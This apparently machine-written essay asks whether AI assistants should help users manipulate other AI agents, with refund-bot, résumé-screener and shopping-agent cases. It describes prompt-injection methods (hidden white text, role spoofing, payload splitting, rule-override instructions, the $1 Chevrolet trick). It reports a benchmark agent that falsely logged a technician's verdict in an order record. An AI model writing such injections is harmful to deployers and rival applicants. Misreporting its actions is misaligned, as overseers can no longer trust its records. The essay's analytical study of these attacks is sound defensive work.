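# Whether AI systems should help users manipulate other AI systems

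## The request, the parties and six running cases

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to read messages or documents and then acts on them, for example by paying a refund or ranking a job application. People who deal with such agents sometimes want to trick them, and some ask another AI system for help. A customer might ask ChatGPT or Claude for a message that will make a retailer's refund bot pay a refund. A job applicant might ask for hidden text that a résumé screener will read but a recruiter won't see. The question is when, if ever, the AI system that receives such a request should help.

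Both systems may be chatbots, and may run on the same underlying model, so they need separate names. The *assistant* is the model the user asks for help. The *target agent* is the system the user wants to influence, and its *deployer* is the company or person that runs it and bears the consequences of its decisions. A *manipulative input* is text or other content meant to make the target agent act against its deployer's instructions or purpose by means other than relevant reasons or evidence. For example, a complaint disguised as an order from head office is a manipulative input, while a photograph of the broken kettle is evidence.

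### How an agent takes instructions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. To turn a model into a refund bot, the deployer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, that set out when to pay and when to refuse, and connects the model to tools such as an order database. When a customer types a message, the model looks up her order and receives the result as more text.

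*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the instructions, messages and tool results form a single stream of tokens. A set of formatting rules, the chat template, marks where each message begins and ends and labels it with a role, such as user or tool.

AI companies train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the deployer's instructions take priority over the user's, and the user's take priority over tool results. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an account of the company's published rules for its models, describes a similar scheme in which every instruction has an authority level. Text that arrives through a tool ranks lowest. The first version of those rules, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already called for models to treat instructions inside attachments and tool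 outputs as information. So if a delivery note contains a sentence ordering a full refund, the bot should treat that sentence as an odd fact about the note and continue with its task.

Sometimes it pays the refund instead. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparing prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary form field and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent this by writing queries in which the database can never read a form entry as a command. A language model has no such separation, because instructions and data are both just text from which it predicts the next token. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone who lacks the model's powers can use them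 by misleading it, and doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem completely.

That account needs a small correction, because the stream does contain information about who is speaking. Edelman and colleagues point out that the chat template marks message boundaries with special tokens that no customer or web page can produce. If someone types out the name of such a marker, the software breaks it up into ordinary text. A model could always identify the speaker from the most recent genuine marker alone, and even a very small network could do this. Models don't reliably learn to use the markers because, in ordinary training data, a user's message carries the user label and also reads like something a user would write. Style therefore identifies the speaker correctly nearly every time, but it can fail when somebody writes a web page in the style of a user.

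There is direct evidence that style affects the role a model assigns to text more than the label does. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained "role probes", simple classifiers that estimate this role from the model's internal activity. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different labels, so the probes could learn only the labels' effect. They then tested the probes on a conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's own reasoning. On average, the probes scored these passages as the model's reasoning at 85% with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text.

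This confusion goes along with real failures. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that success rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. Edelman and colleagues imitated both a user's style and the formatting around a user's message in simulated email, calendar and banking tasks. The planted request succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The conditions favored the attacker, because the researchers allowed any text into the tool results, without the filtering a real product might apply, and the planted requests were ordinary chores that the models would have done for a real user. The experiment tested whether models mistake planted text for a user's message, so it provides little evidence about how readily they would do something plainly harmful.

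### Injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection means putting instructions into what an AI system reads so that it follows them instead of its proper instructions. It is *direct* when somebody types the instructions into the chat. The software developer Willison (2023) gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection*. He told GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text included an instruction to use the English of an eighteenth-century pirate instead, and GPT-3 followed that instruction.

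Injection is *indirect* when the instructions sit in a document, web page or message that the system reads while doing a task. Willison credits the term to Kai Greshake and collaborators. In Willison's mildest example, the academic Mark Riedl added a line to his profile page, in white text on a white background, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Bing's chatbot then described him as one.

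Some people use the word more narrowly. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attack as the work of a third party, neither the user nor the AI, and compares it to phishing. The pirate doesn't count under that definition, because the user typed the text. *Artificial intelligence prompt injection*, government guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, does count text typed into the chat. The broader usage suits refund bots better, because a customer who tries to trick one is talking to it directly.

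Jailbreaking is getting a model to produce what its own safety rules forbid. For example, if a company has trained its model never to swear, a user jailbreaks it by getting it to swear in a story about a sailor who stubs his toe. The two categories overlap. A user who pretends his message comes from the system's developer to get round a safety rule is doing both. Most commercial cases, however, belong to only one category. A refund bot that pays out too much has broken its deployer's instructions, but it hasn't been jailbroken, because no model's safety rules forbid refunds.

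### Who is involved

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a human customer-service worker who can give refunds and gift cards. The company has to trust the worker to pay for the right reasons, but customers may lie to or threaten the worker. OpenAI assumes some customers will succeed, which is why companies also cap how much any one worker can give away.

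The parties in that picture are the company, its agent and the customer. A request for help adds the assistant, which has commitments of its own. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) names the "principals" that Anthropic's Claude is there to help: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and the end users. When a customer asks Claude to help her with a retailer's bot, the retailer is normally none of these, though its money is at stake.

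These requests usually affect bystanders too. When an applicant uses a trick to move up a shortlist, someone else moves down. That person doesn't know about the assistant or the hidden text, and may not even know about the screener.

People often confuse the question of whether the target agent resists manipulation with the question of whether the assistant should help manipulate it. The experiments above address the first question, as does OpenAI's rule about attachments and tool outputs, which covers what a model should do when it *reads* a page containing instructions. The rule doesn't cover what a model should do when its user asks it to *write* such a page. The same model may face both situations, and training it to ignore planted instructions doesn't determine whether it should write them. How easily the target can be fooled doesn't by itself make an attempt right or wrong, but it is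 relevant because it affects how much damage a manipulative input is likely to do.

### Six cases

Six requests will serve as test cases. In each of them a user asks the assistant for text.

1. **The undeserved refund.** A customer has worn a coat all winter and wants her money back. The retailer owes her nothing under its terms or the law. She asks for a message that will trick its refund bot into paying.

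2. **The refused refund.** Another customer returned a faulty coat on time. The retailer owes her the money, and its bot keeps refusing. She asks for a message that will get the bot to pay, by a trick if need be.

3. **The résumé.** A job applicant wants to add instructions to his résumé, invisible to a human reader, that tell the employer's AI screener to rate him highly. David C uses almost exactly this example to explain indirect injection. The bystanders are the other applicants.

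4. **The product page.** A seller wants text for her website that will steer shopping agents to her product. In 2023 Willison was already imagining hidden text that told AI systems to favour one product in a comparison. Here the deployer's role splits in two, since a technology company runs the agent and a shopper pays for whatever it buys. Rival sellers lose the sale.

5. **The developer's bot.** A developer asks for a set of attacks to run against a customer-service bot, which she says is hers. If so, she is both user and deployer, and the only system at risk is her own. If not, she is asking for the means to attack a stranger's.

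6. **The author's website.** An author wants text on his own site that will turn away AI scrapers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. The target agent comes to him, and he never invited it.

The first two cases differ only in whether the retailer owes the money, and the assistant will often have just the customer's word for that. In the fifth, it will often have just the user's word about who owns the bot. In the third, fourth and sixth, a machine later reads the text from a document or page, so any injection would be indirect. The customers in the first two cases type into the chat themselves.

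### How common the target agents are

AI customer-service agents are already common. Salesforce's *State of Service* (2026) surveyed 3,075 service professionals in March and April, and 66% said their organisation used agentic AI, up from 39% a year earlier. When AI helped resolve a case, it did so without a human 40% of the time. Salesforce sells these agents, so the figures may be high. Gartner's *Survey Finds Customers Are Three Times More Likely to Use Third-Party GenAI* (2026) covered 3,566 customers and found that they were about three times more likely to take a service problem to an outside AI tool than to the company's own chatbot. Some used the outside tool to carry out tasks as well as to get answers. These surveys don't show how many customers ask for help manipulating a company's AI, but they do show that assistants are involved in a great many disputes with companies.

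Estimates of AI use in hiring depend heavily on who is surveyed. SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27% worked in departments that used AI in recruiting, with résumé parsing among the routine uses. Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé tools, surveyed 1,500 American hiring managers and hiring team members for *AI impact on hiring 2026* (2026) and reported that 58% use AI to screen résumés. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since SHRM asked HR staff about adoption in their departments, while Resume Genius asked people involved in hiring about their own use of AI tools, which could include pasting applications into a chatbot. SHRM also found that 60% of very large organisations had AI somewhere in their HR departments, against 33% of small ones, so applicants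 to big employers have more reason to expect that AI will read their applications.

Shopping agents are newer, and the headline figures for them need careful reading. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that orders placed by AI agents over the five days to Cyber Monday were 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. Forter, which screens online orders for fraud, gives no absolute count, and a multiple that large is easy to reach from a very small base. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe processed in total over the same period in 2025.

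The seller in the fourth case still has reason to care. According to Forter, 80% of agent orders in the week of Black Friday went through the store's own web pages, where the agent reads text the seller controls. An AI system can also send business to a shop without placing the order itself. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that the number of human shoppers who clicked through to American retail sites from an AI service rose 91% in a year, and that their visits were 72% more likely to end in a purchase than visits from elsewhere. Advertising made for people is a poor way to influence agents, which respond to it less than human shoppers do, according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026).

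## What it means to manipulate a machine

Philosophers developed their accounts of manipulation for cases in which one person influences another, and it isn't obvious that any of these accounts fits a refund bot. "Manipulate" can also simply mean "operate", as when a pilot manipulates the controls of a plane. If tricking a bot is manipulation only in that sense, calling it manipulation isn't a criticism, and any objection has to be based on the trick's effects on people. If it's more like tricking a clerk, it may be wrong even when nobody loses much.

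### Accounts made for people

People usually contrast manipulation with both coercion and rational persuasion, which suggests that it works by bypassing the target's reasoning. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) shows how hard it is to turn that idea into a definition. If "bypassing" is taken literally, the definition covers subliminal advertising (if that worked as people imagine) but leaves out guilt trips and nagging, which the target notices and thinks about. If it means any non-rational influence, the definition covers dressing up for a job interview, which hardly anyone would call manipulation. Moti Gorin does better by defining manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it bypasses the target's reasoning.

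A bot may have no faculty of reason for manipulation to bypass. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that reasons never guide a language model's outputs, because a probabilistic mapping learned from data fully describes how the model works. If he is right, a photograph of a broken kettle and a forged order from head office act on the bot in the same way, and the literal account gives no way to distinguish them. Gorin's version still does, because it concerns the message, and only the photograph bears on whether the retailer owes a refund. Noggle worries that "reasons" in accounts of this kind could mean moral reasons, prudential ones, the reasons a person actually has or the ones she thinks she has. This is less of a problem for a bot, since the task its deployer gave it largely settles what is relevant.

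Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as a broad form of trickery. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals: a belief should be true, and an emotion should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make one of these fall short of its ideal, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous without cause. This seems to require a target with beliefs, and there is now some evidence on whether language models have them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 different outputs, including stated probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they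 had held back. The predictions ranked answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones.

A good model that has accepted a false report of a torn coat will presumably answer many different questions as though the coat is torn. For the purpose of predicting the model's behavior, that is a false belief. Whether it is a belief in any deeper sense is disputed. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of philosophical theories imply that language agents have beliefs and desires, while *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems genuinely have the intentionality people attribute to them. The trickery account can mostly be applied here without settling that dispute. When a bot handles a customer's message as if head office had sent it, as in the role confusion that Ye and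 colleagues measured, it has made an error by its deployer's standard, whether or not it believes anything.

Other philosophers think of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The manipulator makes the target worse off for refusing, for instance by nagging or by threatening to withdraw a friendship. This account applies poorly to machines, because a refund bot is no worse off when a customer sulks at it. Yet the tactics work on models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which seven persuasion principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3% on average. The experimenters called the pattern "parahuman". In the simulated emergency-care consultations of *SycoEval-EM* (2026), models gave in to five persuasion tactics at similar rates, from 35.1%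 to 39.3%.

Like a worn-down parent, these models end up doing what they would otherwise have refused to do. Noggle has more recently proposed that pressure and trickery both work by inducing mistakes, with pressure leading people to act against their better judgement. A bot that correctly determines that no refund is due but pays after the fifth plea fits that description fairly well, though it doesn't follow that the bot felt any pressure.

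The remaining account holds that manipulation must be hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Noggle objects that guilt trips and nagging are often open. Applying the account to machines raises another problem, because the white text in the third case, the résumé, is hidden from the recruiter but not from the screener, which receives it like any other line. The account therefore fits the case well if the recruiter is the person whose decision the applicant is covertly influencing.

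Most research on AI and manipulation concerns AI systems that manipulate people, not the manipulation of AI systems. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses such systems, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still defines "AI manipulation" as an AI system covertly steering its user. Carroll and colleagues organise the possible definitions by whether the system has an *incentive* to change people, whether it *intends* to, how far the influence is *covert*, and whether it does *harm*. They need an elaborate account of intent because nobody can simply ask a recommender system what it intends. Their test for intent is whether an observer can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they say explicitly that this implies nothing about minds or moral status.

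When the target is a machine, some criteria become easier to apply and others harder. Incentive and intent are easy to establish, since a user who wants a trick message has usually told the assistant what she wants and why. Covertness, which Carroll and colleagues define as a person's lack of awareness, has to refer to the deployer or someone else behind the agent. Harm also needs a person, unless the agent has interests. The method Carroll and colleagues use for intent can be applied to the target, though, by describing what it means for an agent to go wrong in terms of its task, without referring to its mind.

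### From a clear layout to a hidden command

Five inputs illustrate what counts as manipulation. An applicant or a customer might use any of the first three with a clear, or nearly clear, conscience. A useful test for each input is whether the same text would help someone without a good claim as much as someone with one.

A clear résumé layout would not. Standard headings and plain dates help the screener extract what the applicant has done, and they make a thin career as easy to see as a strong one. This is optimisation for a machine reader, and the deployer has good reason to want it. It is more innocent than wearing a suit to an interview, since the interviewer learns very little from the suit about what the candidate is like day to day.

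*Added keywords* may or may not be manipulative. An applicant who has spent years "keeping clients happy" and changes this to "account management", because the advertisement uses that phrase, is stating a true fact in the employer's vocabulary. If another applicant pastes in every term from the advertisement, the list gives the employer no evidence of their qualifications, because an unqualified person could do the same and gain as much from it. Even a true keyword can be used manipulatively, as when someone who knows Python repeats the word forty times in the hope that the screener counts occurrences.

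Whether an emotional plea gives a bot a relevant reason depends on what the deployer has left to the bot's discretion. Suppose a customer writes that she needs the money for her mother's funeral. If the retailer allows goodwill refunds for hardship, she has given a relevant reason. If the policy leaves no room for hardship, she has still done nothing odd, because people mention their troubles to whoever they are dealing with. A user who asks an assistant to write a heartbreaking message because models tend to give in to such messages is doing something different. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". This user is treating the funeral as a causal lever, even if the funeral is real.

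Hard bargaining looks similar but usually isn't manipulation. A customer who tells the bot she will cancel her subscription unless the retailer pays has openly stated a consequence that the retailer can weigh. She is pressuring the company through the bot. Joel Rudinow, in another account that Noggle discusses, counts pressure as manipulative only when someone aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. One threat to cancel doesn't meet that condition, but sending it sixty times because the model tends to give in around the fiftieth does.

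Another case is the *false statement of fact*, as when the customer who wore her coat all winter writes that it arrived with a torn lining. Trickery theorists would often count this as manipulation, since they treat deception as a special case of it, but here it is more useful to keep plain lies separate. The bot is supposed to consider damage, and the lie succeeds only because the bot does its job properly with false information. A careful human clerk who couldn't inspect the coat would pay too. An assistant can therefore explain why it won't invent a torn lining without relying on a theory of machine manipulation.

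The separation is imperfect. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks on its agents increasingly resemble social engineering, which deceives people with plausible stories, and that filtering out these attacks becomes as hard as detecting a lie. Falsely claiming to be someone, such as the retailer's own supervisor, counts as manipulation here because it serves to change whose instructions the bot follows rather than to provide evidence about the coat.

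A *hidden command* is the clearest case of manipulation. Invisible text that instructs a screener to give a high rating contains no information about the applicant and would work equally well in anybody's résumé. It influences the rating without giving a reason for it, misleads the screener about whose instructions count, and escapes the recruiter's notice, so the only element missing is pressure.

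### Who is wronged

People seem to feel that less is at stake when they deceive a machine. Wilkinson's *What's wrong with lying to a chatbot?* describes an experiment in which participants tossed a coin and reported the number of heads, earning more money for a higher number. Cheating was three times as common when they reported to a machine as when they reported to a person. The cheaters may have been right that they weren't wronging the machine, but they were still taking money from whoever funded the payments.

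The most straightforward candidate for the victim of the manipulation is the deployer, who delegated a decision and gets a different one from the one it asked for. Rudinow gives an example of someone who is manipulated without believing anything false. A man who wants a bed on a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital and requests his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but her hospital's rules force her to admit anyone an officer brings in with such a request. The man has got her to do something she didn't want to do by gaming the system she works in. A retailer whose software automatically honours whatever its bot approves is in the psychiatrist's position, and the bot is in the officer's. The retailer has a complaint whether or not the bot believed what it was told.

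Some philosophers would object to the label. Mills prefers to reserve "manipulation" for interference with how someone thinks, and here nobody at the retailer thought anything at all. Perhaps what happened was simply a taking of money. Sophie Gibert has a view that makes this objection harmless: she argues that wrongful manipulation is never wrong *as* manipulation, only because it infringes some other right. If so, the undeserved refund wrongs the retailer because the money belongs to the retailer, and the argument over the label can go on without affecting the complaint. (Whether the law treats a machine as something a person can deceive is a separate question.)

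Another objection is that the deployer accepted the risk when it put a machine that could be confused in charge of refunds. This has some force as a criticism of the deployer's prudence. But a company that caps its bot's refunds because it expects some trickery hasn't agreed to be tricked, just as a shop that budgets for theft hasn't given anyone permission to steal. The deployer is harder to defend when its bot makes a bad decision, as in the refused refund, where the retailer owes the money and the bot won't pay. On Gibert's view, a trick that extracts exactly what the retailer owes may infringe no property right, though the retailer could still claim a right to settle disputes through its own procedures. The strength of that claim depends on how good those procedures are.

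People who rely on the target agent's output may be wronged even when the deployer isn't. For example, a shopper asks her agent for the most durable kettle under £40 and buys the one it recommends, without knowing that the seller planted an instruction in the product page. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation applies here without adjustment, whether or not the agent has a mind, because the seller has covertly influenced the shopper's decision by exploiting a weakness in how she makes it, namely her reliance on the agent.

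The recruiter who trusts a shortlist is in the same position as the shopper. The other applicants aren't, because nobody has steered their decisions, but they have lost a place in a ranking. Wilkinson thinks this sort of unfairness is potentially the most important reason not to lie to a chatbot. His example is a hospital chatbot that asks patients on a waiting list whether their symptoms have worsened. A patient who falsely answers yes may move up the list and make someone else wait longer. However, the chatbot seems incidental, since a lie on a paper form would displace the same patient. Unfairness therefore explains why certain tricks are wrong, but not anything special about tricking an AI. It also explains little about the undeserved refund, where only the company that runs the bot relies on it.

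That leaves the target agent itself. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will, in the near future, be conscious or robustly agentic (roughly, able to pursue goals through their own planning and reasoning). Such a system might be a moral patient, meaning its interests would matter for its own sake. In the Asterisk interview *Are AIs People?*, Robert Long, the report's lead author, reluctantly put the odds at 5% for the best systems of the time and 40% by 2030.

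In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden writes that if AIs become moral patients, it may be wrong to deceive them in certain ways. His egregious example is earnestly begging an AI to trust in one's goodness and then immediately betraying it. Most of his argument is practical. He wants AI companies to be able to make deals with AIs whose goals differ from ours, for example by paying a model to reveal that it is misaligned, and such offers are useless if the model has good reason to think they're fake. He therefore proposes that companies never deceive AIs about these deals, that they reserve a special phrase and always tell the truth when using it, and that they compensate AIs that are harmed by helping them.

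None of this rules out misleading a refund bot. Finnveden thinks it can be acceptable for a company to deceive its models in safety tests. He also accepts that companies can't stop users from lying, and suggests making models aware that the people they talk to may not be trustworthy. But lying to AI systems has a downside even if they aren't moral patients. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that humans already lie to AI systems routinely in testing, so an AI offered a genuine deal could reasonably doubt it. Users who lie to bots add to that doubt, though presumably not by much, since the deals that matter would come from AI companies.

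Sceptics reject the premise. Wilkinson doubts that anyone can deceive or wrong a chatbot, because it has no mind or ability to reason. Keshet holds that a model's apparent intentionality derives from the people who produce and interpret its text, and that its outputs are not its own commitments. Smolin and Wilder's results don't refute either view, since a pattern can predict a model's behaviour without the model having experiences or interests. Even if we grant the premise, it is unclear what the bot loses. A person who discovers she has been tricked may feel humiliated or lose her job, but it is hard to name a comparable harm to a bot that wrongly pays out £60 and moves on to the next customer. The bot may be a moral patient, but it doesn't follow that this might hurt it. The welfare report takes no position on what humans would owe to AI systems with interests. In the six cases, then,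 the target agent's own claim currently adds very little to the claims of the people behind it. More capable agents with lasting goals of their own could change that.

### The working definition and its unclear cases

This section keeps the opening definition of a *manipulative input* as content meant to turn a target agent against its deployer's instructions or purpose without relevant reasons or evidence. The deployer's task for the agent determines what is relevant, so applying the definition doesn't require deciding whether the agent has beliefs. A false claim to authority over the agent counts as manipulative, while a plain lie about the facts of a case is classed separately as lying.

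The definition also leaves open whether a manipulative input is wrong. The philosopher Allen Wood recommends defining words like "manipulation" this way, because an argument should identify the facts that justify a condemnation, not build the condemnation into the vocabulary. Most philosophers hold that manipulation is at most presumptively wrong, so good enough reasons can outweigh or even cancel the objection. The definition doesn't settle what honesty requires of an assistant that writes manipulative inputs for someone else, either.

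This definition leaves several requests unclear. "Meant to" covers the user who wants a trick, but many users will ask for "whatever works" without caring how. Marcia Baron argues that aiming to get one's way while being reckless about the methods is enough for manipulation between people, and Michael Klenk bases his account of manipulation on that sort of carelessness. On their view, the request is suspect. It seems fairer to judge the text that the assistant would produce, because "whatever works" can include a well-organised complaint with the receipt attached.

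A bot's instructions can also differ from its purpose. Suppose a retailer's written policy promises refunds for faulty coats, but its bot malfunctions and refuses one. Using a forged order to make the bot pay is manipulative, but it produces the result the deployer asked for, in line with both the bot's instructions and its purpose. In the developer's case, the attack breaks the bot's instructions with the full approval of the person who wrote them, if she really is that person. A shopping agent serves both a technology company and a shopper, whose purposes may differ. If the company prefers products that pay it a commission, a hidden instruction that sends the shopper to a cheaper and better kettle would work against the company and in favour of the shopper.

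A visible notice on the author's website asking scrapers to leave gives them a relevant reason to do so, or at least makes a request that their deployers can choose to respect. If the author puts the request in invisible text and phrases it as a command from the scraper's operator, it becomes prompt injection. The case is still awkward, because he is using his own site to stop an uninvited agent from taking something of his.

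## Harm to the company and to other people

When a customer tricks a refund bot into refunding a coat they have worn all winter, the retailer loses the price of the coat, which is easy to count. A tricked agent can also hand over somebody's personal data, and staff then have to spend time putting things right. The company may switch the agent off or make it stricter with everyone, and either way honest customers are worse off. If the agent's job is to give advice, nearly all the harm may fall on the people who follow it.

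### The one-dollar Chevrolet

The best-known case cost the company very little. In December 2023 people discovered that the sales chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, ran on ChatGPT and would talk about almost anything. The Autopian reports that it helped with code for the equations of fluid flow in one chat and recommended a Ford in another. A software engineer called Chris Bakke then told the bot to end every reply by saying it was a legally binding offer. The bot accepted his offer of $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which had a starting list price of $58,195 according to VentureBeat.

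Bakke never got the car because the dealership didn't honour the deal, according to Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot into ‘selling’ him a Chevy*. Aharon Horwitz, the head of Fullpath, which supplied the bot, said it didn't give away any secrets about the dealership. He told reporters that most people had failed to make it depart from its script, though they "were at it for hours", according to Futurism.

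The main loss was the service. The Autopian reported more than 3,000 attempts to hack the bot in one weekend. Fullpath shut it down on the Watsonville site, and other dealerships began disabling theirs. Horwitz (2023) wrote that week, in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*, that the product had been handling thousands of chats a day. Presumably, some shoppers with ordinary questions about cars lost a tool they were using.

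Tricking a chatbot can now cost a company more than the Watsonville incident suggests. The Watsonville bot could promise a car but couldn't transfer one, whereas a refund bot connected to a payment system can send money before anyone at the company looks. Even a promise may now cost more, since PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts have begun to hold companies to what their chatbots say.

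### How often the tricks work

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, measured how readily models give way to customers who want something they aren't entitled to. The benchmark covers ten kinds of customer service, from airlines and banks to a games store, and has 100 attack scripts in five families:

- role play, where the customer claims a rank or gives the bot a new persona
- obfuscation, which disguises the request, for instance by encoding it
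- payload splitting, which breaks the request into harmless-looking parts for the bot to reassemble
- adversarial suffixes, which add pressure or strings of nonsense at the end
- instruction manipulation, which tells the bot to disregard its rules

Zhang sent every script to five models. Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored each model's first reply from 0 to 5 on how fully it complied with the request. A score of 4 or more counted as a success for the attacker.

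| Model | Attacks that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% | 20.9% to 31.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 16.1% to 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 10.2% to 19.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 5.7% to 12.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% | 3.9% to 10.7% |

On average, the attacks succeeded about 16% of the time. These rates come from a regression that adjusts for differences between domains and judges, though the adjustment shouldn't matter much because every model faced the same scripts and judges. The type of business mattered more than the model. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time on the airline bot, about 28% on the hotel bot, and between 13% and 17% on the bots for the bank, the car dealer and the electronics shop's hotline. They succeeded only 2% to 6% of the time on the housing, healthcare and second-hand marketplace bots. The most effective technique was payload splitting,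 at 26.2%, followed by adversarial suffixes at 19.3%, role play and obfuscation at 12.3% each, and telling the bot to ignore its rules at 10.2%.

These figures measure how often the bots agreed to something, not how often companies lost money. The bots had no tools, so no money moved. The test stopped after one reply, so it missed any bot that would refuse twice and then give in, or agree and then ask for a receipt. The airline figure is based on only about ten scripts. The bots had instructions to be agreeable and to follow company policy, but these mostly didn't specify the policy, so it is hard to tell an unauthorised concession from a permitted one.

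The scoring has problems too. Both judges were among the models tested, so each scored its own replies. They ranked the five techniques in nearly the same order, but two language models can make the same mistakes, and Zhang recommends checking such scores against a human-audited sample. The intervals in the table are probably too narrow, because Zhang calculated them by resampling individual scores, which treats the two judges' scores for the same reply as independent. Newer models have since replaced all five that were tested.

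Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a working refund bot in *TACT-Bench*. They gave retail agents a written policy, 33 tools and a customer database, and had GPT-5.6 Sol play a customer who keeps arguing after a refusal. Averaged over six models, the agents failed in 39.3% of attacks. In more than half of those failures, the agent resisted the trick but then didn't complete the permitted alternative, such as an ordinary return, so the shop lost nothing directly. The agents did something forbidden or unauthorised in 17.3% of attacks, with rates ranging from 6.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 24.8% for Mistral Large 3.

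So a test with tools and long conversations gives a figure close to Zhang's average, although the two studies count different things. Failure rates again varied widely between scenarios, from zero when the customer tried to return a final-sale item to over 90% when she wanted a refund sent somewhere the policy didn't allow. In one conversation, an agent shipped a free replacement for a $1,899 sofa and wrote in the order record that a technician had declared the original a total loss, although no technician had seen it. Staff who later checked that order would find nothing wrong, which suggests that companies may undercount their losses.

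### A million chats a month

To see what such rates could mean in money, suppose a large retailer's bot handles one million chats a month. In 0.5% of them the customer tries to trick the bot, 20% of those attempts succeed, and each success costs $80. The monthly loss is

1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.20 × $80 = $80,000.

Now suppose that AI assistants will write the trick for anyone who asks. More people try, because it takes less skill and effort, and the attempts are better. If attempts double to 1% of chats and the success rate rises to 30%, the loss is

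1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.30 × $80 = $240,000.

The two changes multiply, so a doubling and an increase by half triple the loss, from an average of 8 cents per chat to 24 cents. That wouldn't ruin a retailer of this size, and the bot may well remain cheaper than the staff it replaced. The retailer could also cap automatic refunds at, say, $20. The same 3,000 successes would then cost $60,000, but honest customers owed $80 would have to wait for a human.

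All these numbers are invented, and the benchmarks can support only some of them. A success rate of 20% is realistic. The share of customers who try is a guess, since neither study observed real customers. The best available evidence for the effect of an assistant's help is an indirect comparison in TACT-Bench. An attacker who knew only the goal and the facts of the case caused failures 20.5% of the time, compared with 39.3% for one with a prepared story and a sequence of tactics. That is a bigger jump than from 20% to 30%. But the same language model played both attackers, so the "unprepared" one was already a fluent negotiator, and the percentages include the failures that cost the shop nothing directly. How much an ordinary customer would gain is still unknown.

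Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested a more persistent kind of help, in which an AI attacker searches through more than 200 strategies for one that works. Even Claude Code, the most robust of the agent systems they tested, did what the attacker wanted in about a quarter of cases. Payment and shopping systems resisted the attacks better than email and calendars did.

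An assistant's choice differs from a friend's because it is repeated across many users. Someone who helps a friend trick a refund bot costs the retailer $80, and the matter usually ends there. An assistant's behaviour comes from its training, and a model that agrees to one such request will probably agree to most requests like it, whoever sends them. Whoever trains the model is therefore choosing an answer for all of these users at once. Tricks written by assistants would also be much harder to block. At Watsonville people copied a trick they had seen online, and a company can block a message that thousands of people are copying. An assistant would write each customer a different message to fit their order.

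The same reasoning applies to the good an assistant does. If a third of those 3,000 payouts went to customers whose valid claims the bot had refused, $80,000 of the $240,000 is money the retailer owed anyway. The total measures harm only to the extent that the customers weren't entitled to their payouts.

### What honest customers pay

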